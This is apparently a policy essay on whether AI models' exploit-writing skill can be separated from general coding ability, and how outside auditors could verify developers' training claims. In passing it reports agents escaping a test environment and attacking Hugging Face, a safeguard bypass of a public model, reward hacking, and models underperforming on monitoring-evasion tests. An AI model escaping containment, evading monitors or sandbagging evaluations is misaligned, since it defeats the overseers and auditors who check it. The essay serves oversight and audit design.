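If a model hacks well because it is good at everything, a warning about its hacking also advertises its other skills. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that some announcements of dangerous cyber skill may be "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a computer-industry term for marketing by alarm. They point to developers' enormous need for capital and to a leaked 2023 Google memo, which argued that no AI company had a lasting advantage over its rivals. They infer this motive and call this part of their discussion speculative.

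A developer can have a lot of money at stake. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed paperwork to list its shares. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* describes many organizations "clamoring for access" to the model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release.

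If danger were mainly a sales pitch, Anthropic should have emphasized it in its filing for investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

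### Was the Mythos announcement hype?

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks it largely was. He points out in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown, exploitable flaws. On one well-known benchmark, the score rose from 66.6% for Opus 4.6 to 83.1% for Mythos Preview, which Newport considers solid incremental progress. (The failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.) Newport also cites researchers who examined Anthropic's examples. One noted that the attack on Firefox worked only with certain common security features disabled. Another, Stanislav Fort, ran the AISLE test mentioned earlier, in which all eight open models recognized one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

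A reader commenting under Newport's essay quotes AISLE's caveat that the testers gave the models the flawed function directly, often with hints. The reader also notes that a similar claim by Hugging Face's chief executive, which Newport lists as separate evidence, was about the same experiment.

Independent tests provide stronger evidence against the critics on exploit development than on discovery. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, largely because of exploit tests. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight model on ExploitBench but achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. It also completed a simulated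 attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have seen those results. Still, it is hard to explain such a large gap in exploit development between the best closed models and a leading open one as marketing.

However, a real jump in skill doesn't make the skill inseparable. Newport suggests that Mythos Preview may be a version of Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. If so, much of its advantage would come from targeted training, which a developer could presumably have left out.

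### Responsibility, rules and restricted access

A developer who attributes hacking skill to progress itself has less to answer for about its training choices. This incentive is inferred, but OpenAI has made a similar argument about a different problem, models misbehaving. In July 2026, agents running on its experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when California sued in November, an OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the agents had "gone rogue", because this shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

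The claim also makes rules against training for offense look pointless. If a model learns to hack from ordinary coding, a ban on attack exercises burdens its developer without protecting anyone. This incentive is also inferred. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. Such a rule would not restrict training, which suits a developer who wants to keep control over it. But someone who sincerely believed the skill was inseparable would also favor the rule.

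If nobody can remove the skill, the obvious remedy is to restrict who can use it, and the developer benefits because it usually chooses those users. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners and then to some 40 more companies, and later sent the US government a list of 111 further organizations, which the government approved. In October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it spread alarm to get rules that favored it. But he was attacking the company's support for AI regulation, and an accusation isn't evidence of a motive.

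Restricted access also has drawbacks for the developer. Anthropic couldn't sell its best model to most customers. It later added about 50 organizations to the approved list. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that this damaged Anthropic's relations with security officials, who suspected one of the added organizations of ties to China.

### The missing safer design

Under American product liability law, a person hurt by a product can sue for defective design. Many states require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the manufacturer could have made without spoiling the product or making it far more expensive. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, includes this requirement in its definition of a design defect.

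The inseparability claim denies that a model could lose the dangerous skill and keep the useful ones. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers say that the developer should have sold a model that couldn't write exploits. The developer replies that such a model would also be a poor programmer. A central question in the case is then how much programming ability the model would lose along with the ability to write exploits. If it would lose almost none, the hospital could point to that model as the alternative design.

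The benefit depends on where the case is heard. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer sued in California might have to prove that the skill is inseparable. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's highest court refused to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. A plaintiff could also propose an alternative that the inseparability claim doesn't rebut, such as a better classifier or stricter identity checks. It is also disputed whether an AI model counts as a product, and whether its developer is liable for a criminal's choices. This legal incentive is inferred, and its value is therefore uncertain.

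California's suit against OpenAI doesn't directly raise the question. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not product liability. Attorney General Rob Bonta did compare AI to products when he announced the suit, saying that nobody may build or test a car or a toy that can hurt people without proper safeguards. But the case is about testing and oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

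An inseparability claim would be a poor defense to those charges, because a company that believes it can't remove a dangerous skill has more reason to contain the model. California also uses OpenAI's own warnings, which go back nearly a decade, to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

A design-defect argument is more likely in Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT because its grounds include strict liability and negligence (PPC Land, 2026).

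In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, using the companies' own warnings to argue for stopping them. The groups accept the companies' predictions of catastrophe and argue that the companies neither fully understand their systems nor have a reliable way to control them. A developer who says that danger comes with progress gives such plaintiffs a reason to ask a court to stop development.

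### The export controls of June 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 showed how much trouble a developer can face for selling a model that still has the dangerous skill. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Two days later, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else and mentioned that his researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy stressed that the cyber skills of other companies' models worried him too.

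On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes and no earlier warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade the officials (Fortune, 2026). That evening the Commerce Department required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

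Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that the Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (quoted in Kahn). Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

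On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic added more safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

When a public model has a dangerous skill, any bypass of its safeguards can become a national security matter. Anthropic could have answered the government far more easily if Fable 5 had never had the skill. The episode also changed what the company had reason to emphasize. In April it explained how exceptional Mythos Preview's skills were. In June it explained that what Amazon had gotten out of Fable 5 was ordinary, a point it had a clear interest in making because it wanted its models back on sale. Both statements can be true, because Amazon's technique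 reached simple flaws rather than long chains of exploits.

### What Anthropic said about finding and fixing

Moussouris, the security executive who examined the bypass, wrote that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block nearly all uses of the technique, but doing so caused more false alarms in routine coding, so Moussouris was partly right.

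In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic set out what its classifiers should allow. The post calls all security capabilities "dual use" and divides requests by difficulty and by how much they favor attackers, without claiming that finding and fixing flaws are separate skills. Users may debug code and fix flaws that are simple or already known. The classifiers should block exploit development and "high-uplift" discovery, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. For work that both criminals and professionals do, such as testing a network by breaking into it, Anthropic says the difference is who does it and with what authorization.

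This scheme sorts requests rather than skills inside the network, and it makes a skill's danger depend on what else is on the market. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it then would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer can therefore lower a skill's official risk by selling the skill widely. Weeks after the post, Anthropic released Opus 5, which found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own test. Some discoveries that Fable 5's classifiers had to block may then have stopped counting as high-uplift.

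### The reward for leaving the skill out

Opus 5 also shows what a developer gains from saying it can at least partly separate the skill. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which stresses the model's lack of cyber training, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's on the same work. Fewer interruptions are a documented benefit to paying customers, although the 85% is Anthropic's own forecast.

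It is less clear that the missing training justified the lighter safeguards. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes them as the same as Fable 5's, except that every user may search source code for vulnerabilities. Both models still block requests to write exploits. The safeguards therefore seem lighter mostly because they allow users to look for vulnerabilities, rather than because Opus 5 is weak at writing exploits. Anthropic could reply that finding vulnerabilities is less dangerous in a model that often can't turn them into attacks.

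In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz adds a political benefit, the hope of a calmer government, but predicts that avoiding cyber training and keeping the model relatively small "won't work for long". This political incentive is inferred. The June controls can't have prompted the policy of avoiding cyber training, because Anthropic had already left cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8 in May.

In the same announcement, Anthropic attributes Opus 5's better hacking to general progress and advertises the model's weakness at exploitation. It has something to gain from each statement, so outsiders can't tell from its interests alone whether the skill is separable.

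### Innocent explanations

A developer that doesn't know where a skill came from may say that it came with general progress. The advocacy groups criticize the companies for this lack of understanding, but it would also explain a sincere mistake.

Separation experiments are expensive too. On the estimates given earlier, three models the size of Beam would cost roughly $29 million to $84 million. That is less than a tenth of 1% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand, but twins of its largest models would cost much more. Processors may be scarcer than money, and those training a twin can't train the next product. Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing checkpoints the company already has. A developer might still have a good reason to keep those results private, because a precise account of which training produces exploit skill would help others build it.

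A developer also has a self-interested reason not to look for a way to remove the skill. If it finds a cheap method, regulators may require it to use that method, and its records could give a plaintiff the missing alternative design. A developer that never runs the experiment avoids both risks. This incentive is inferred, but it would apply even to a company that had never said anything false.

### How much a failed attempt should count

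These incentives affect how much an outsider should infer from a developer's report that it tried and failed to remove the skill, but they don't make the inseparability claim false.

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the skill can or can't be removed cheaply. If it can, a team that badly wants to succeed has an 80% chance of finding the method, and a team with little reason to succeed has a 20% chance. If it can't, both teams are certain to fail. These numbers are invented. After a failure, the probability that the skill is removable is

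keen team: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

reluctant team: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The keen team's failure lowers the probability that the skill is separable from 50% to 17%, while the reluctant team's failure hardly changes it. The reluctant team may have failed without cheating, by trying only two standard methods before it stopped.

So the people who try to remove the skill should gain from succeeding, and a developer's own failures to remove it should count for little unless its records show a serious effort. The incentive is reversed when a developer reports that it has removed the skill and wants lighter safeguards in return. The testers should then be people who have a reason to recover the skill.

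## What would an outside auditor need to see?

How much an outsider can learn about an inseparability claim depends on what the developer opens to inspection. In 2024, audits of leading models relied mostly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends the model requests and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the weights and the calculations inside the network (white-box access), as well as the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results (outside-the-box access).

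Testing the inseparability claim requires finer categories of access, because "outside-the-box" access could mean a one-page description of the training data or a complete log of it.

### Seven levels of access and four claims

| What the auditor gets | Origin: nobody trained for the skill | Prediction: it rises with general competence | Removal: removing it costs a lot of competence | Durability: it returns after removal |
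| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published scores | Raise suspicion at most | Can test it across released models | Can't test it | Can't test it |
| Use of the model with safeguards off | Adds little | Gives more reliable scores, including for unreleased models | Can check whether a model has really lost the skill | Can test whether prompts or manuals restore the skill |
| Fine-tuning | Adds little | Reveals skill that ordinary tests miss | Can refute it if simple unlearning works | Can settle it for the retraining methods tried |
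| Weights and activations | Add little | Add little | Can refute it with any unlearning or ablation method | Can help show whether the skill is gone or hidden |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Show when the skill appeared | Can test it within one model's training | Supply a starting point for a training ablation | Add little |
| Inventory of training data and tasks, with reward-hacking rates by phase | Can refute it, or support it if the inventory is complete | Can explain exceptions | Shows what to leave out of a twin's training | Adds little |
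| Computing power to train twins | Can settle it | Shows whether the skill still rises without the suspected tasks | Best test of leaving the skill out | Shows how fast a model that never had the skill learns it |

Published scores can be wrong in ways that no reader could detect. Anthropic found that one of its tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster, gave results that depended on the processor each run happened to use. When Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed type of processor, Opus 4.7's speedup rose from about 35 times to 51 times.

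An auditor who can use the model directly may still be unable to find the limits of its skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It had access through an API (an interface for sending a model requests from a program) and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. METR was assessing whether the model could automate AI research, but tests of hacking have the same weakness. An auditor can show that a model has a skill by watching it succeed, but to find out where the skill ends, the auditor needs tasks that the model fails.

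A developer can let auditors fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, through a remote interface without revealing the weights. Auditors can then measure how quickly a removed skill returns, but they can't run RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, because it trains the network toward chosen activations and they can supply only text. They also need the weights to check whether a skill is hidden rather than gone, as Shone and Dunlap did when they restored a few dozen neurons.

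A developer could easily provide checkpoints. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 mentions that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points during training. Checkpoints are less useful if they are far apart. If the developer added three new kinds of task between two checkpoints and the exploit score jumped, the auditor couldn't tell which kind was responsible.

An inventory of tasks also looks feasible, because Anthropic already searches its training environments for particular problems. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's environments for reward hacking opportunities before training, and separately searched for environments that might reward power-seeking. A similar search could look for tasks that reward an attack. But Anthropic had not measured how well its main check worked and knew the check had missed some faulty environments,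 so an auditor would have to test the search as well as read its results.

Few auditors could pay for twins. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, which is a lot for a nonprofit. On the earlier estimates, a single set of twins the size of Beam could use up all of that money, so the developer would have to supply the computing power.

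### What developers have opened so far

Outsiders have gained much more access since 2025, mostly to study whether models might act against their developers' wishes. None of the reviews on METR's list is about whether a skill can be removed.

The early reviews relied mainly on documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, internal documents, written answers and interviews. METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

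For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these lowered the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Withheld material can therefore change an outsider's judgment.

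Developers have also shared unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, the unedited text in which a model works through a task before it answers.

Some evaluators have worked inside the companies. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, with substantial access to internal systems and help from staff (METR, 2026). In July and August, he did similar work at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They had an escort and used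 OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff and later published a shorter account. OpenAI also let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher work on its premises for six days to study the attack on Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

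In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published two reports three weeks later. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions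 and to disclose that there were redactions.

An audit of an origin claim could end the same way. METR might read the training records, report that it agreed with Anthropic, and be unable to show anyone why. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing before the audit on a few statistics that METR may publish whatever the results, such as the share of rewarded tasks that involved an attack.

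METR has already asked for most of the access that such an audit would need, though for a different purpose. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of AI misbehavior to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, and interview staff. It also wants them to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behavior. An auditor could check whether particular runs reinforced exploit development in the same way.

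Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff have social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it, but that doesn't remove social ties. For the inseparability claim, shared beliefs may matter more than social ties. If the auditor and the developer both assume that hacking skill comes with coding skill, neither will look hard for a way to separate them.

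### How the evidence could mislead

A developer could leave attack tasks out of the inventory, by mistake or on purpose. The basic check is to read a random sample of the training log, which the auditor must choose. If a fraction f of all training episodes contain practice at attacking, and the auditor reads n of them, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of training episodes contain an attack, an auditor who reads 299 random episodes has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 0.01%, which is how often Mythos Preview got around network restrictions during training, the auditor needs to read about 30,000. An AI model can read that many, but even if it found no attacks, a run of 100 million episodes could still contain up to about 10,000. The auditor should therefore take extra samples where attacks are likely, such as episodes with unexpected network traffic. The auditor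 should pay particular attention to episodes that earned a reward, because training makes the behavior in them more likely.

A sample of the log can't reveal episodes the developer left out. The auditor can look for those by comparing the log with a separate record, such as the data center's count of processor-hours. If the logged tasks add up to only 90% of the hours, the developer has to account for the rest.

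The inventory may also list attack practice under a harmless name. Anthropic's training in ordinary computer use, for example, included login screens that rewarded a model for guessing a password. The auditor should therefore classify the sampled tasks without relying on the developer's labels.

The auditor can estimate how many attack tasks a search misses by planting some in a copy of the inventory. Suppose they plant 100 disguised attack tasks, and the search finds 80 of them along with 40 real ones. The search probably catches about 80% of such tasks, so there are about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real ones, and it missed about ten. This estimate is too low if the real tasks are harder to recognize than the planted ones.

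A developer can easily rig a removal experiment to fail. It can leave debugging out of the retain set, the examples that unlearning is supposed to protect, so that the model gets worse at debugging as well as hacking. It can also run many versions and report only those that damaged the model. The auditor should therefore see the settings and results of every run, including abandoned ones. The team should also have to remove a harmless control skill, as in the earlier worked example.

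In 2025 METR, an outside group, reviewed an experiment of this general kind. It recommended changes to OpenAI's tests of a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, and published a summary of its advice and OpenAI's follow-up. But a review can only improve a developer's own attempt. An auditor who doubts the developer's motivation should give a second team the same access and pay it more if it succeeds.

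The model may score below its ability because someone trained it to, because it is trying to fail, or out of habit. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card contains two examples that look like habit. In the test of speeding up model training, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, though its best attempts came close to those of the higher-scoring Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on tests of evading monitoring, but came close to Mythos Preview's ordinary score after Anthropic optimized its prompts or fine-tuned it on successful attempts. Auditors can likewise optimize prompts or fine-tune the model for exploit tasks. They can also read the raw reasoning for signs that the model is holding back, although it might not write this down.

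An altered model may also do badly on ordinary engineering for some superficial reason, which makes removing the dangerous skill look more damaging than it is. The auditor can check for this by briefly training the altered model on ordinary engineering tasks and testing both skills again. If it recovers its engineering score and still can't write exploits, most of the apparent damage came from the removal method. The auditor should give the original model the same training, since it might improve too.

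### Proving what went into the training

The auditor also has to know that the developer hasn't edited the records since the audit began, which can be checked with hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one. Before the audit, the developer calculates a hash for every record in the training log, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes it. When the auditor asks for a particular record, the developer supplies it with the few hashes needed to recalculate the published one. The auditor can then confirm that the record was in the original log without seeing the rest of the log. The auditor can also use a hash of the weights to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer named at the start.

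Hashes don't stop a developer from committing to a false log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to test the log against the model. The developer provides the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the data listed next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. If the developer also trained on unlisted data, the two should differ.

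They also proposed a test that needs less computation. Models temporarily remember the text they have just seen, so a checkpoint should predict the most recent training text better than similar text it hasn't reached yet. If it doesn't predict the text that the log lists as recent any better, the developer probably didn't train on that text.

The cheaper test can expose false entries in the log, but an auditor looking for hidden training on attack tasks mostly needs to find omissions. That requires retraining, and few auditors could afford to repeat more than a small part of a large run. Suppose the log divides the training into 100 stretches and the auditor repeats ten chosen at random. If the developer hid attack tasks in 30 stretches, the auditor has only about a 2% chance of missing them all. If it hid them in a single stretch, that chance rises to 90%.

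Even an honest repeat of the training run won't match the original exactly, because different processors round numbers slightly differently and the differences accumulate. An auditor could therefore miss a small amount of hidden data. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact matches across three types of Nvidia processor, but the larger of their two models had only 117 million weights.

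Reinforcement learning makes the audit harder because the model generates its own training data. The auditor would need the recorded attempts, their scores and the environments that produced them. With a checkpoint from the time of those attempts, the auditor could check whether the model was likely to have written them, and then score them again.

A zero-knowledge proof would in principle let a developer prove that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), producing such a proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image network with 10 million weights. The process may have become faster since then, but Beam uses more than two thousand times as many weights for each token.

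For now, an auditor of a frontier model would have to combine hashes, random samples and reruns of a few stretches of training. These checks could make a large deception risky for the developer, but they couldn't rule out a small one. Even with a perfect log, the auditor would need a training ablation to find out whether a task taught the model to hack.

### Legal powers to demand access

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and can request access to the model through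 an API or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission could probably use these powers to obtain some training records. The Act already requires developers to document the type and origin of their training data and how they selected it, though only as a description. To get the full task inventory, the Commission would have to argue that it needs the inventory to judge whether the developer has properly assessed and reduced the risk of cyberattacks. Neither article mentions checkpoints or obliges a developer to train a twin, so the Commission's clearest power is to test the finished model.

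Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, including risks from cyberattacks. They may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code calls for giving evaluation teams relevant training data "where appropriate", which leaves companies a lot of room to refuse.

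According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The accord is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. Neither account describes any guarantee of access to training records.

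Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the pledge that comes closest. In a passage Gyges quotes, he commits the company to embedded evaluators who will help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. But their purpose is to assess alignment (whether models behave as intended), not to trace where the models' skills come from, and Anthropic could withdraw the pledge.

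A lawsuit might uncover more, because American courts can order a party to hand over relevant records. If a hospital argued that a developer should have sold a model without exploit skill, it would likely request the developer's training logs and the records of its removal experiments. But the court could keep these confidential, and the case could settle before anyone published a finding.

### Trade secrets and leaks

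Developers have good reasons to guard these records. Anthropic calls training information commercially sensitive and said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A rival would learn a great deal about how to build a similar model from a complete list of reinforcement learning tasks. The part that explains the exploit skill would also help anyone who wanted to train that skill on purpose.

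Auditors can also leak confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. METR (2026) had earlier described its precautions, including six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

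Having the auditor read the logs in a locked room on the developer's premises, using one of the company's own computers, reduces the danger further because there is no second copy to steal. But the developer then controls the equipment and can watch what the auditor looks at. Few people can work in the room, and nobody outside it can repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

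A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, avoids some of these problems. The developer and the auditor agree on a program, which the enclave runs on data that the auditor can't see. It releases only the agreed result, with a signed record of which program it ran. An auditor could use one to search an entire training log for attack tasks and receive only the counts. But the enclave can't verify that the log is genuine, so the developer must first commit to the log with a hash. The auditor would still need to read some episodes in person to check that the program classifies them correctly.

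Secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing the removal tests. Outsiders can measure an altered model's exploit and engineering scores without learning how the developer trained the original. Most unlearning methods require access to the weights, but outsiders can run their code on the developer's machines without taking a copy. A developer that wants to protect its training methods can therefore allow a serious test of the removal claim, though not of the origin claim.

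### A model audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A developer might say, for example, that its model's skill at exploit development came with better coding and can't be removed. An audit should therefore begin by turning such a statement into a structured claim that outsiders can verify or falsify.

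1. **Agree on the claims.** The auditor and the developer publish the tests, the target and the loss that counts as substantial. Here the exploit score must fall to a fifth, and a loss of 3 points on long engineering tasks is substantial. They also list the numbers that the auditor may publish whatever the result.
2. **Fix the records.** The developer publishes hashes of the weights, the checkpoints, the task inventory and the training log. Only then does the auditor choose which parts to sample.
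3. **Measure the model.** The auditor tests it with safeguards off, fine-tunes it to bring out hidden skill, and keeps some test tasks secret for later.
4. **Trace the skill.** The auditor runs the exploit and engineering tests on each checkpoint, searches the log for rewarded attacks, and compares reward-hacking rates across the phases of training. If the exploit score jumps when a group of tasks enters the training, the developer runs a training ablation on those tasks from the preceding checkpoint.
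5. **Try to remove it.** The developer's team and an outside team, which earns a bonus for success, each try several methods on exploit development and on graphics programming. The auditor checks the best result on the secret tasks.
6. **Try to bring it back.** A third team retrains the altered model on exploits and records how much training it needs. For comparison, it gives the same training to a model that never had the skill, if one exists.
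7. **Train filtered twins if necessary.** If every removal attempt has failed, the developer trains smaller twins with and without security documents, large enough that the unfiltered one can write exploits.

The auditor should give a separate verdict on each claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the exploit score tripled soon after the developer added a group of "software repair" tasks to the training, and that many of those tasks rewarded the model for triggering memory flaws. The copy trained without them writes half as many exploits and is just as good at engineering, so the origin claim is false, at least for half of the skill. The outside team reaches the target with an engineering loss of 1 ± 1 points, so the removal claim is also false. But 500 examples restore the skill, while a model that never had it needs 20,000 to learn it. The durability claim is therefore true for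 that method, and the developer has a good reason not to publish the altered model's weights.

If all the removal attempts had failed, the auditor could say only that none of the methods tried had separated the skill, and would list those methods with the money and time spent on each. We could be more confident in that conclusion if the same teams had removed graphics programming without damaging other skills, and if the filtered twin had also become worse at engineering. The auditor should date the conclusion, since someone may find a better method.

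The last possible verdict is "not tested". If the developer refuses to provide the checkpoints or the log, the auditor should name the missing records and give no opinion on the origin claim. The developer could still claim that the skill arose by itself, but not that an auditor had confirmed it.
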